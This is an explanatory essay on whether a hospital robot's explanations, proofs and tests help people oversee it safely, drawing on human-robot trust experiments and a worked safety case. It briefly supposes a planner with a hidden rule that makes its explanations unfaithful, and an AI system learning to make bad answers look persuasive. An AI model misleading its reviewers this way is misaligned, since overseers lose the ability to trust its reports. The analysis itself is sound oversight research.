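Model checking can establish that a robot meets its specification, but it gives only a rudimentary understanding of why, according to *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021). At the corner, a proof about the single-reading policy shows that the collision risk given the sensor reading is at most 0.02% for every crossing the model allows. The explanation covers a single crossing after a clear reading, and includes the miss rate above which the robot would have crept, about 19%. Even many such explanations would not establish what the robot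 does after an alarm.

Suppose an engineer knows from watching the sensor on the ward that it misses 30% of people. At that miss rate, the robot would hit somebody about once every 17 days. The engineer reads the 19% threshold, realises that the robot should already be creeping, and stops it. The proof could not have revealed this problem, because it assumes the model's 10% miss rate.

An engineer who read the proof's assumptions might also have noticed the 10%. But a realistic model may contain thousands of numbers, and a list of them does not show which ones affect a particular choice or how wrong they can be before the choice changes. A good explanation picks out a few numbers and gives the margin for each. An engineer could also get the 19% from a verifier by checking the rule for a range of miss rates, so the two methods overlap.

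*Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems* (2026) brings explanations closer to proofs by defining them formally for systems that keep responding to inputs, and by giving algorithms to check them. A sufficient reason is a set of facts that guarantees an outcome whatever the other facts are. In the corner model, an alarm is a sufficient reason to creep. Like a proof, this explanation covers every crossing with an alarm, but only if the model is right.

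### When an explanation can stand in for proof

The engineer could stop the robot in time only because several conditions held together. The explanation gave the planner's real reason, the engineer knew something that the model lacked, there was time to act, and the robot made few enough decisions for somebody to read about this one. If any of these is missing, the unsafe plan goes ahead. The share of unsafe plans that a reviewer stops is therefore a product:

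share stopped = r × f × k × t

Here r is the share of unsafe plans that somebody reviews, f is the share of reviewed unsafe plans whose explanation reveals the flaw, k is the share of revealed flaws that the reviewer recognises, and t is the share of recognised flaws that leave time to intervene. If a reviewer sees every plan, the explanation reveals the flaw in 80% of the unsafe ones, the reviewer recognises it half the time, and there is always time to act, the reviewer stops 40% of unsafe plans. Perfectly faithful explanations would raise this only to 50%. Reviewing one plan in ten, with the other shares unchanged, would cut it from 40% to 4%.

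Faithfulness matters most when a reader uses one explanation to predict other choices. Suppose the robot has the hidden rule from the earlier example, which overrides the threshold when the robot is late. An engineer who trusted the 19% threshold might enter the true miss rate of 30% in the model and expect the robot to creep, but it would still go at full speed when late. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) notes that a precise, correct explanation would help a certification authority assess a machine-learning system, but that the field lacked concrete methods for showing that an explanation is correct. With a planner, engineers can at least test an explanation by replanning.

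Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argued instead that for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it lets a person check the answer. Suppose a program claims that a maze has a way out and draws the path. Anyone can trace the path to check that it works, however the program found it. This explanation is a certificate, like the ones for paths between parked beds. But a path that runs through a wall does not show that the maze has no way out. If the program claims that one of three exits is the nearest, a path to that exit does little to help a person check the claim, but Fok and Weld expected that the shortest paths to all three would help.

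A nurse could check some of the robot's explanations in this way. If the robot says that its route leaves half a metre beside every parked bed, the nurse can measure the gaps. The explanation at the corner is harder to check. The nurse can redo the arithmetic, but neither that nor one safe crossing would show whether somebody is behind the corner 2% of the time. Fok and Weld acknowledged that chance limits how far anyone can verify a recommendation.

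The reader also has to know something relevant that is not in the model. Someone who knows only the planner's numbers can catch a mistake in the calculation, but not a mistake in the numbers. Even a well-informed reader may miss a combination of faults. Suppose the sensor really misses 15% of people and somebody is behind the corner 3% of the time. The robot's explanations give thresholds of 18.7% and 3.7% for these facts, so both look acceptable. Together, they put the risk after a clear reading over the limit:

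0.05 × (0.03 × 0.15) / (0.03 × 0.15 + 0.97 × 0.95) = 0.0243%

Each threshold assumes that everything else in the model is correct. A proof that covered miss rates up to 15% and people being present up to 3% of the time would have to include the worst combination of the two, and it would rightly fail. A robot with twenty parts that can each break has 190 possible pairs of faults and 1,140 possible sets of three. A model checker can check them all if the model includes them, but a reader sees explanations only for situations somebody thought to ask about.

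When a robot moves fast, there is no time to read its explanation while it acts. The robot's two-sentence explanation at the corner has 35 words, which take about nine seconds to read at four words a second. At one metre per second, the robot travels about nine metres in that time. The engineer could read an explanation before the robot reaches the corner, but the sensor would have no reading yet, so the engineer would be reviewing the rule and not the action. Reading it afterwards can protect only the next person. A shield can act during the crossing because it can decide in a fraction of a second.

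The number of decisions is just as hard to manage. If the planner sets the speed ten times a second, it makes 36,000 decisions an hour. Reviewing only the 200 daily crossings of the corner, at a minute each, would take more than three hours a day. Reviewing the rule and its thresholds once is much less work, but it is enough only if the robot follows the same rule at every crossing, which requires a proof. The engineer still has to judge whether the thresholds fit the ward.

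A reader also needs the power and the will to intervene. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four conditions for effective oversight: causal power over the system, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. An explanation mainly helps with epistemic access, and supplies only part of it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) includes in epistemic access knowledge of the possible interventions and their consequences, so a nurse should also know whether pressing the stop button might leave the robot in front of a fire exit. In a study in *Don't blame me* (2026), people overseeing a drone felt that they knew less and were less causally connected to its crash when they had no meaningful choice.

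### How many unsafe plans get through

Suppose 1 plan in 100 is unsafe and a reviewer can approve or refuse each plan before the robot starts. If the reviewer catches 40% of the unsafe plans, 0.6% of all plans are unsafe but approved. The table extends this to 10,000 plans, of which 100 are unsafe. All the rates are hypothetical.

| Reviewer | Unsafe plans caught | Safe plans wrongly refused | Unsafe plans that pass | Safe plans lost |
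| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 0% | 100 (1%) | 0 |
| Sees only the plan | 40% | 5% | 60 (0.6%) | 495 |
| Has a useful explanation | 70% | 5% | 30 (0.3%) | 495 |
| Has a persuasive explanation | 20% | 1% | 80 (0.8%) | 99 |
| Has a useful explanation and is very cautious | 90% | 20% | 10 (0.1%) | 1,980 |

The persuasive explanation is worse than none, because the reviewer approves more unsafe plans with it than when seeing only the plan. But the hospital might prefer it, because the reviewer refuses only 119 plans in all, compared with 535 without an explanation, so deliveries run more smoothly and fewer people complain. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) lists wrong decisions and manipulation among the harms that poor explanations can cause.

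Fok and Weld described how explanations can lead a reviewer to pass an unsafe plan, when the program gives a credible reason for a bad decision, or to refuse a safe one, when it explains a good decision badly. A reviewer who suspects that a plan is good despite its explanation still has to judge the plan from scratch.

Refusing safe plans can also hurt people. In the table, the very cautious reviewer stops 20 more unsafe plans than the other reviewer with a useful explanation, but refuses 1,485 more safe ones. If one in twenty unsafe plans injures someone, the extra caution prevents one injury on average. If refusing those 1,485 safe plans injures more than one patient, for example because a drug arrives late, the extra caution causes more injuries than it prevents.

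These figures also show when explanation can make up for missing proof. Suppose 60 of the 100 unsafe plans break the rule in the model, while the other 40 look safe in the model but are unsafe on the ward. A shield that enforces the rule in the model stops the 60 but not the 40. A reviewer who catches 70% of both groups does better, letting only 30 through. With both in place, 12 get through. If instead 90 of the 100 broke the rule in the model, the shield alone would let 10 through and the reviewer still 30. Explanation is therefore worth most when most of the danger comes from errors in the model and someone knows enough to spot them.

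The shield's figure is more secure than the reviewer's because it follows from a proof about the model, while the reviewer's 70% is an average that may fall on a busy night. A strict limit is also hard to meet with review alone. To let through at most one unsafe plan in 10,000, a reviewer would have to catch 99% of the unsafe plans. Four reviewers who each caught 70% would be enough if their mistakes were independent, but they would all be reading the same explanation and might well make the same mistake.

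### Does explanation produce only trust?

A critic could accept this arithmetic and still argue that explanations mostly make people feel better about a robot. Lyons and colleagues describe an experiment that supports this view, in which a robot that had made navigation errors offered to lead people to an emergency exit in a virtual building. If the robot explained its earlier failure or apologised just before people decided whether to follow, their trust recovered completely, even though its navigation had not improved. The same words had no effect on trust when the robot said them immediately after the mistake.

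*Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for* (2023) goes further and concludes that rigorous validation is far more useful to end users than explanation. It compares AI systems to medicines, which patients trust because of clinical trials, even when nobody can explain how a drug works. The comparison is fair for harms common enough to appear in a trial, but it helps less at the corner, where a trial of the monthly limit would take 24 years. The paper also accepts that explanations can be useful for developing and monitoring a system. The engineer who stopped the robot was monitoring it, so the objection applies more to explanations for patients and nurses than to that case.

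Israelsen and Ahmed argued that designers should calibrate what people do with a system, such as approving its plans or switching it off, rather than the trust they report, because the two may not match. By this standard, an explanation improves safety only if it leads somebody to act differently when the robot is unsafe. An explanation that produces only trust, like the persuasive one in the table, makes reviewers refuse fewer plans, both safe and unsafe. The useful one makes them refuse more unsafe plans but no more safe ones. A hospital can test whether an explanation does this by mixing plans with known faults into those it gives reviewers. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, argued that explanations have a pivotal role in making self-driving cars safer, but noted that researchers had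 not rigorously explored their safety benefits.

Whether an explanation can justify trust also depends on who supplies it. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that an explanation can do so only if people can test it, perhaps with experts' help, and if its provider would lose something if caught giving a false one. Both conditions hold when a hospital buys robots from the same manufacturer for years and can rerun the planner itself, but neither holds when a company that may have to pay compensation gives a patient a single explanation after a collision.

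## Whether explanations help people judge safety

The hospital example used invented figures for the share of unsafe plans that reviewers caught (40% or 70%). Researchers have measured how real people respond to a robot's explanations, and the results depend heavily on what the explanations contain.

A good explanation should produce calibrated trust, which means that people rely on a system in proportion to its reliability. A nurse with calibrated trust lets the delivery robot go ahead when its plan is safe and stops it when the plan is unsafe. Increasing nurses' trust in the robot helps only if they trusted it too little before. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) therefore asked designers to maximise trustworthiness, a property of the robot in its setting, rather than people's trust in the robot.

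Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by recording whether people follow the system's advice. Trust and reliance can differ because people also follow advice to save time or effort. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025), a paper about language models, treats overreliance as a behaviour, such as accepting a wrong answer, rather than a feeling.

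### A robot that says whether a building is safe

*The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) reports the experiments closest to the hospital's problem. The researchers recruited 220 people online and analysed results from 202. Each participant searched a simulated town with a robot scout, in three missions of eight buildings. The robot had a chemical sensor, a camera and a microphone. It used a POMDP to estimate the chance of danger, then declared the building safe or dangerous. The participant decided whether to wear protective gear, which took 30 seconds to put on and 30 to take off. Entering a dangerous building without it was fatal, and the team had to start the mission again.

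Some participants worked with a robot that was always right. The others had one with a faulty camera that could not detect gunmen, so it sometimes declared a dangerous building safe. *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, by Wang, Pynadath and Hill, gives the error rate as one building in six (16.7%). Its averages match the larger paper's for the groups they share, so it is a second report of the same data, not a replication.

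All the robots announced a verdict, and some added an explanation that a program filled in from the POMDP. One kind of explanation listed what the chemical sensor and camera detected, and another also included what the microphone detected. A third gave only a confidence level, such as "I am 78% confident about this assessment." The table shows the averages for the robot with the faulty camera.

| | No explanation | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence level |
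| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in the robot's ability (1–7) | 4.31 | 4.28 | 6.07 | 6.15 |
| Felt understanding of its decisions (1–7) | 3.66 | 4.46 | 5.71 | 5.51 |
| Recommendations followed | 74.2% | 77.0% | 81.5% | 84.6% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 91.9% |
| Missions completed | 52.2% | 43.0% | 93.7% | 97.0% |

The two-sensor explanation was no better than no explanation, because a participant who had worked out that the camera was unreliable still could not tell whether there were gunmen inside. The microphone and the confidence level both helped people pick out the bad recommendations. The microphone could detect a suspicious conversation when the camera showed nothing. The faulty camera's readings sometimes conflicted with the other sensors', which lowered the robot's confidence when it was wrong.

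When the robot was always right, none of the explanations made a significant difference. Participants chose correctly 93.4% of the time without an explanation and 87.8% of the time with a confidence level, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Explanations did not stop people from rejecting some of the robot's correct advice either.

The participants excluded for incomplete answers had all been in groups that received explanations, which could have made those groups' results look better than they were. But the effect is too large to be explained by these exclusions. Even if all the excluded participants had failed every mission, the groups with three sensors or a confidence level would still have completed around 70% of their missions with the faulty robot.

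### Following right advice and rejecting wrong advice

Trust scores alone would have been misleading, because when the robots stated a confidence level, participants gave the faulty robot, which had a broken camera, 6.15 out of 7 and the perfect robot 6.18. Wang and colleagues suggested that people trusted the faulty robot more when it explained itself because the explanations made it more useful.

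The share of recommendations that people followed is also hard to interpret by itself, because it mixes good advice with bad. It is possible to separate them. Suppose the robot is wrong in a share e of cases, people follow it in a share F, and they decide correctly in a share C. With only two choices, a decision is correct if the person follows right advice or rejects wrong advice. The share of all decisions in which people follow wrong advice is then

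(F + e − C) / 2

Dividing this by e gives the share of wrong recommendations that people followed. Dividing (F + C − e) / 2 by 1 − e gives the share of right recommendations that they followed.

A later experiment suits this calculation well. For *Is It My looks?*, Wang, Pynadath and colleagues recruited 61 students at an American military college. Each student completed eight missions of 15 buildings, with a new robot each time. Every robot was wrong about three of the 15 buildings, and in half the missions the robot stated its confidence. An injury now brought a three-minute penalty instead of restarting the mission.

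The table applies the formulas to both experiments. The percentages for the 2016 experiment are rough, because some participants restarted missions and saw the same buildings again.

| Experiment and explanation | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct decisions | Correct if people always followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016, none | 78% | 57% | 71.9% | 83.3% |
| 2016, two sensors | 81% | 59% | 74.0% | 83.3% |
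| 2016, three sensors | 91% | 34% | 87.0% | 83.3% |
| 2016, confidence level | 96% | 28% | 91.9% | 83.3% |
| Students, none | 86% | about 100% | 69% | 80% |
| Students, confidence level | 90% | 35% | 85.1% | 80% |

Without an explanation, the students accepted almost every wrong recommendation and rejected some right ones, so they would have done better by always following the robot. When they were shown a confidence level, they did better than they would have by always following it, so their own judgement helped. But they still followed about a third of the wrong recommendations.

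The rise in correct decisions is much better evidence of calibration than the share of recommendations students followed. Students with explanations followed 78.9% of recommendations, close to the 80% that were right, and Wang and colleagues took this as a sign of calibration. The match proves little by itself, because someone who followed 80% of recommendations at random would decide correctly only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

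### Feeling that one understands

The students also had to name the robot's faulty parts. They scored 0.41 out of 1 without explanations and 0.28 with them, although they felt they understood the robot better when it gave its confidence. A confidence level does not indicate which sensor has failed. The researchers suggested that students without explanations had to work out for themselves what was wrong, while the others relied on the stated confidence.

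That trade-off may be good for a nurse who only has to decide whether to stop the robot, but it is bad for the engineer who has to repair it. Questionnaires could also mislead here, because a hospital that asked its staff whether they understood the robot would have recorded an improvement.

The same experiment also tested whether trust depended on a robot's appearance or on how it responded to its mistakes. Half the robots looked like dogs and half like ordinary wheeled machines. After the first mission, students trusted the dog less, at 3.58 compared with 4.39, but from the second mission onwards appearance made no significant difference. Some robots also admitted each mistake and promised to update their algorithms after the mission. Students never worked with the same robot again, so they could not see whether it had been updated. These admissions and promises had no significant effect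 on trust or decisions overall, though they may have raised trust slightly, from 2.86 to 3.13, when the robot gave no explanations.

In *The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations*, Wang, Pynadath and colleagues tracked how trust changed over three missions. Their data came from 105 people, probably including some from 2016, since three of the four groups are the same size as earlier ones. Trust scores did have some connection with behaviour, in that people who followed the robot's first recommendation in a new mission had reported more trust just beforehand than those who didn't.

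People's trust in the robot was more closely related to how often they decided correctly than to how often they obeyed it. The correlation between trust and correct decisions rose from 0.26 in the first mission to 0.54 in the third, while the correlation between trust and obedience never exceeded 0.28. The most trusting participants were those who rejected a wrong recommendation and then followed the next one, which was right. They apparently trusted the robot because they could tell when it was wrong. However, the correlations don't show what caused what, and success may simply have made people feel more positive about the robot.

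### Following a faulty robot

In a staged emergency, people did much worse at rejecting bad advice. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot led each of 26 participants to a meeting room, and did it badly for half of them. When a smoke alarm went off minutes later, all 26 followed the robot's directions.

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) adds that the volunteers were mostly college students who did not know the purpose of the research. The faulty robot took people into the wrong room or drove in circles, and the experimenter told a few of them that it had broken down. When participants opened the door, they saw artificial smoke, and the robot pointed them towards an exit at the back of the building. They could instead have left through the doorway they had come in by, which had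 exit signs. In further trials the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

A hidden researcher controlled the robot, so this was not a test of a planning agent, and the robot did not explain its actions. The study is still relevant to the hospital because people who had seen a robot fail did not necessarily use that knowledge under pressure. The robot was labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", and the researchers thought participants may have treated it as an authority. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), from the same line of research, adds that the effects of people's prior attitudes to automation, the type of emergency and the robot's humanlike features were still speculative.

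The result also depends on the setting. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) simulated an evacuation on a computer screen. The robot first led people to a meeting room, taking a pointless figure-of-eight route. In the emergency, it pointed one way while a crowd of animated people ran the other. With no message from the robot, only about 12% followed it. Four groups, each of about 60 people, saw different messages.

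| Robot's message | Followed the robot |
| --- | --- |
| None (from an earlier experiment) | 11.9% |
| Asked people to follow it | 22.0% |
| Added that it was a robot | about 25% |
| Added that it was an emergency robot | 31.7% |
| Added that it knew the closest exit | 44.1% |

Only the last two messages differed significantly from no message. The two exits were equally far away, so the explanation that persuaded the most people gave them no advantage, much like the one in the hospital example. Nayyar and colleagues worried that empty reasons, such as "because I am a robot", might also persuade people, but they had too little data to confirm it.

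A second experiment compared a one-sentence reason with a long one that described the robot's camera and its knowledge of the building. The long version persuaded no more people than the short one and added about 7.5 seconds to the evacuation.

People may also fail to ask what a robot is for. *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) concluded that an unfounded belief that a robot is harmless can threaten the physical security of a university dormitory. Hospitals also have locked doors, and staff may hold them open for any robot that seems to be making a delivery.

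### A robot's word against a person's memory

An experiment by a different team is closer to what happens on a ward. Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should I Believe?*, showed 176 people a video of a healthcare robot in a family home. The robot announced that it was 4 p.m. and time for the user's medication, but the user remembered it being due at 5 p.m. When the user questioned this, one version of the robot only restated the schedule. A more transparent version explained that someone had changed the schedule on an iPad through a family sharing account.

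Of the 166 people who chose one of the two times, 68% sided with the robot. The share was 73% for the less transparent robot and 63% for the more transparent one. Neither this difference nor the difference in trust scores was statistically significant. However, the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. A standard 95% confidence interval for the effect of transparency runs from a 25-point drop in the share siding with the robot to a 3-point rise.

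Transparency changed how people explained the conflict. With the less transparent robot, half of the participants blamed the user, usually for misremembering. With the more transparent robot, 22% blamed the user, and 35% thought that somebody else had altered the robot's information. The latter is a better diagnosis, but not everybody who made it acted on it. Among all participants who thought that another person had changed the information, 34% still took the medication at the robot's time, as did 46% of those who blamed the robot.

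People may have been right to side with the robot, since a schedule may be more reliable than memory. The clearer sign of overtrust is that they followed the robot even after naming a reason to doubt it. But they were imagining themselves as the user in a video, so they had no medication to take and no memory of their own to defend. In a real home, they might have called the pharmacist to check.

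### Warnings about a system's limits

The next two experiments tested advice from AI systems that were not robots. They are relevant to the hospital's problem because the reader's task is similar, but no participant had to move quickly out of a machine's way.

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether telling people about a system's weaknesses improves their judgement. In the study, 418 people in the UK assessed an AI system's predictions about 15 photographs of skin lesions. For each photograph, they saw a melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was likely to be, and a map of the areas that had influenced it. Beforehand, some saw example predictions that were confident, unconfident or a mix of both, and others saw none. One group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change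 the prediction.

The warning about these changes had a small effect on how people rated individual predictions, but no reliable effect on their overall trust in the system. Differences between the introductions accounted for about 3% of the variation in calibration for the ratings of individual predictions, while the set of photographs a person saw accounted for about 31%. General warnings therefore seem to matter much less than the particular cases people see.

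Participants' calibration did not improve over the 15 photographs, which is unsurprising because they never learned which predictions were correct. In the robot experiments, people found out as soon as they entered the building. Participants also gave nearly the same answers whether the question was about trust, trustworthiness or accuracy, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.93, so a questionnaire that treats these as separate may be measuring the same impression.

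A poster saying that the delivery robot's sensor sometimes misses people would probably help nurses little. A message shown while a trolley is blocking the sensor is more promising, because it concerns a case the nurse can see.

### Evidence, and answering before seeing the advice

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with 16 AI systems. For one type of question, the players first agreed on an answer without help. They then saw answers from two AI systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer. The players' own answers were right 42.8% of the time and the final answers 81.7%. Picking one of the two AI answers at random would have been right 59.4% of the time.

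Recording the first answer allows each kind of mistake to be counted. Teams gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI answer in 1.7% of the cases where they could have, and failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9%. These results are far better than those in the robot experiments, but the players were experts who had seen how the systems performed, and they could discuss each answer.

Teams abandoned a wrong answer 12% more often when the explanation cited specific clues from the question. Citing evidence was also the only feature that ranked among the six best predictors both of whether an answer was correct and of whether people chose it. People were otherwise drawn to superficial features, such as quotations and words repeated from the question. The best signs of a correct answer were that the system had understood the question and reasoned coherently. A system could therefore learn to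 make a bad answer look good by adding quotations.

Confidence scores were much less useful than they had been with the robot scout. When players relied on them to decide, they were right only 52.3% of the time, because one system's 90% did not mean the same as another's. The scout's confidence had fallen when it was likely to be wrong, and a score that doesn't do this doesn't help people decide whether to trust a system.

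We cannot tell from the tournament whether answering first made people better at using advice, because every team had to answer first. The players also chose which answers to believe, and the researchers did not vary the explanations at random, so clear evidence may have accompanied easier questions. However, Ventura and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people relied less on wrong advice if they had to commit to a judgement before seeing it.

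However, committing to an answer can also make people hold on to a mistake. When a team's wrong answer matched one of the two AI answers, the team failed to switch to the other system's correct answer 64.5% of the time. Similarly, a nurse who has already decided that the corridor is clear may accept a robot's agreement and ignore evidence that both are wrong.

For other questions, teams had to decide in advance whether to let an AI system answer without review, and they could mute it at any point in the game. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting it, but 73% of decisions to mute came later than they should have. A hospital that waits for staff to lose patience with a robot before restricting it should expect a similar delay.

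### One session is not a year on a ward

All of these experiments were short. The robot scout's human partners worked for up to two hours, the quiz sessions lasted about two hours, and the skin-lesion task took about half an hour. With practice, the quiz teams' success at picking the right AI system when the systems disagreed rose from 27% to 75% over the rounds. But learning to use a new system over an afternoon is different from watching one that has worked for months.

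The bigger difference is how often the system fails. The robot scout was wrong about one building in five or six, so its partners soon had a reason to read its explanations. At the blind corner, somebody is there after only about one in 470 clear readings (0.21%). That makes the delivery robot more like the perfect scout, whose explanations made no measurable difference. Wang and colleagues suggested that people with the perfect robot may never have read its explanations closely because they had no need to question its decisions. Nurses who see hundreds of accurate messages may also stop reading them well before the robot misses somebody.

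Relying on AI for a long time can also weaken the skills a reviewer needs. Ibrahim and colleagues list doctors' loss of diagnostic skill as a possible effect. Similarly, a safety officer who no longer walks the corridors will know less about visiting hours than the officer who wrote the robot's rules.

### What to show, and how to test it

An explanation should differ depending on whether the reader ought to accept or refuse the plan. The delivery robot's explanation does not do this for individual crossings. The robot has one sensor, so it gives the same explanation after every clear reading, whether or not somebody is there. The nurse cannot use it to pick out the dangerous crossings, just as the scout's partners could not use the two-sensor explanation. The thresholds are still useful for checking the model.

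The robot would need another source of evidence to help with single crossings. If a microphone picked up footsteps while the main sensor read clear, the message could be "Sensor clear, but footsteps nearby. Check the corner." This identifies the conflict and the action to take, and it is short enough to read. The robot should also slow down by itself when the sensors disagree. An engineer should get the separate readings too, because a single confidence figure could hide a failing sensor.

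Readers may also need to ask further questions. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, cite a review of 34 explanation systems that found most explanations were shallow. Systems that users could interact with and adapt improved understanding the most, but were the rarest. A safety officer planning a route has time to use such a system, but a nurse who meets the robot in a corridor does not.

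The hospital should test the explanation on the people who will use it, in their actual job. Online volunteers and military students are poor substitutes for a night nurse with eight patients. A sensible trial would show one group the plan alone, a second group the plan with the real explanation, and a third the plan with an empty explanation of the same length. All three groups would judge the same mixture of safe plans and plans with known faults, including faults in the model's assumptions as well as its arithmetic. If the empty explanation raises approval as much as the real one, people are responding to being given a reason rather than to its content.

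The engineers should report the share of unsafe plans that each group refused and the share of safe plans that it approved, not just the total approved. They should also compare each group with a policy of approving everything. If 30% of the plans in the trial are unsafe, that policy is right 70% of the time, so reviewers who are right 65% of the time do worse than if they had approved every plan.

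Each group needs about 42 independent judgements of unsafe plans to give the trial an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 70% in the share caught, at the usual 5% significance level. Ten judgements by one nurse do not count as ten independent ones, so the simplest design uses 42 people per group. If only one plan in 100 were unsafe, as in the hospital example, each group would have to judge about 4,200 plans. The trial therefore has to include a much larger share of unsafe plans than real work does, which will probably make reviewers more alert than usual.

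The hospital can test how reviewers perform when faults are rare by planting a few faulty plans in ordinary reviews over several months, with a safeguard that stops the robot from carrying them out. Pagliarani and colleagues similarly recommended running repeated studies with people under conditions such as blocked views and delays, and reporting rare events separately. The reviewers should learn each time whether they were right, because without that feedback they have little chance to improve.

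Questions that test understanding should have right answers. The engineers can show a nurse a new situation and ask what the robot will do, or show another engineer a series of messages and ask which sensor has failed, rather than asking whether the explanation was clear. Trust scores are still worth collecting, mainly to find people whose trust does not match their test results. A reviewer who gives the robot the highest trust score but misses most of the planted faults needs more training or a different explanation, and should not be the only person checking its plans.

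## Reaching a verdict from proof, tests and explanations

By the end of its trials, the hospital may have a proof, measurements of the sensor, a record of crossings and a file of explanations that its staff have reviewed. The safety officer still has to make a decision from this evidence, and one way is to write a safety case, the kind of argument that Waymo uses to approve its cars. According to *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), from the American standards body UL Standards & Engagement, a safety case covers a particular application in a specified environment.

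The argument starts with a top claim, splits it into subclaims that are easier to check, and attaches evidence to each. It also lists the doubts the evidence leaves open, so that an assessor knows what to challenge.

### A safety case for the blind corner

The top claim has to be narrow enough to check. For the delivery robot, it could be that the robot has at most a 1% chance of hitting anyone at this corner in thirty days, outside visiting hours, with the current software and at most 200 crossings a day. A claim that the robot is "safe in the hospital" would also cover lifts and fire drills, for which the engineers have no evidence.

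Suppose the engineers propose the policy that requires three clear readings before full speed. A shield enforces the policy, and they have proved that the policy meets the monthly limit in the model, where the sensor misses 10% of people. They have also tested the sensor in 1,000 trials. It missed 100 times, which is consistent with a true miss rate of up to 12.0%.

Both results look satisfactory until the assessor asks how high a miss rate the proof can tolerate. If all 6,000 crossings in the month follow clear readings, which is the cautious assumption, each can carry a risk of at most 0.0001675%. The highest tolerable miss rate m therefore satisfies

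0.05 × 0.02m³ / (0.02m³ + 0.98 × 0.95³) = 0.000001675

This gives m = 11.2%, which is less than 12.0%, so the proof and the measurement together do not support the claim. If the shield requires four clear readings, the tolerable rate rises to 19.1% and they do support it. However, false alarms then make the robot creep at 18.5% of empty corners instead of 14.3%.

The revised case has four supports:

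| Support | What it contributes | What would overturn it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shield with a proof | In the model, the robot keeps to the monthly limit for any miss rate up to 19.1% | A bug in the shield, an event missing from the model, or a wrong number, such as too few people at the corner |
| 1,000 sensor trials | The miss rate is at most 12.0% | Trials unlike the ward, for example with colleagues standing up when many patients use wheelchairs |
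| 6,000 supervised crossings with no collision | The whole robot has no gross fault | A collision, or a software update that makes the record out of date |
| Explanations reviewed by ward staff | People who know the corridor found nothing wrong with the planner's assumptions | A replanning test that shows the explanations to be unfaithful, or reviewers who miss planted faults |

Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, repeats an old distinction between verification, which checks whether engineers are building the product right, and validation, which checks whether they are building the right product. The proof is part of verification, while the other three supports help with validation because they compare the model with the ward.

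The crossings are the weakest support for the claim. Six thousand crossings without incident show only that the risk is at most about 0.05% per crossing, and the claim requires a risk 300 times smaller. The assessor should also write down what nobody has tested, including the 5% chance of a hit at full speed and the assumptions that creeping is harmless and that the sensor's errors are independent from one reading to the next.

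### Evidence that agrees for the same reason

The shield and the explanations both use the planner's model, so their agreement is not evidence that the model is right. The miss rate in the model comes from the sensor trials, so a mistake in those trials would also affect the shield and the explanations.

Suppose that 1% of the time when somebody is behind the corner, a parked trolley hides them from the sensor. Every reading is then clear, however many the robot takes. The chance of a collision in thirty days is about 6%, six times the limit, but the hospital would probably not notice. The robot would have a 94% chance of finishing the month without a collision, and the sensor trials would show a miss rate of about 10.9% instead of 10%, a difference that chance could easily produce. The proof would still be valid, because it assumes independent errors. The explanations would rely on the same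 assumption, probably without stating it.

An assessor who initially sees a 10% chance that trolleys cause this problem should lower that estimate only to 9.5% after a month without a collision, but raise it to about 92% after a collision.

The engineers can remove the doubt by testing the whole sequence of four readings, which avoids assuming that the errors are independent. They would put a dummy behind the corner, leave trolleys where staff actually leave them, and have the stationary robot take four readings. The claim holds if all four are clear in no more than about 0.13% of trials. About 2,240 trials with no such sequence would support the claim with 95% confidence. At one trial a minute, this would take about 37 hours.

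Simulation would be quicker. Luckcuck cites a study in which a crude simulation reproduced all but one of the 33 bugs found in a robot's field test. But a simulated sensor makes only the errors that engineers program into it, so if they program independent errors, the simulation will have the same weakness as the proof.

The supervised crossings are also more useful if the engineers count every time the robot meets someone after a clear reading, not just collisions, because the robot will usually pass the person without hitting them. The number of meetings after one clear reading can reveal a high miss rate, but a meeting after four clear readings is a better sign that trolleys are blocking the view. The chance of at least one meeting after four clear readings in a month is about 1% if errors are independent and 70% if trolleys block the view.

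### Programs that judge robots

No hospital can pay somebody to watch every crossing, so it may want software to score the recordings. Wan and colleagues surveyed about 150 "verifiers", their term for anything that reads a robot's behaviour and returns a score. They compared them on availability, meaning how cheap, early and frequent the verdicts are, and on credibility, meaning how much a high score says about the task. They sorted the verifiers into four families:

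| Who or what judges | Example at the corner | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person | A nurse watches a recording and decides whether the robot passed safely | Costly, and people may disagree |
| A rule or formal method | A program checks the robot's distance from people against a written limit | Reliable only if the rule, the measured positions and the model of motion are right |
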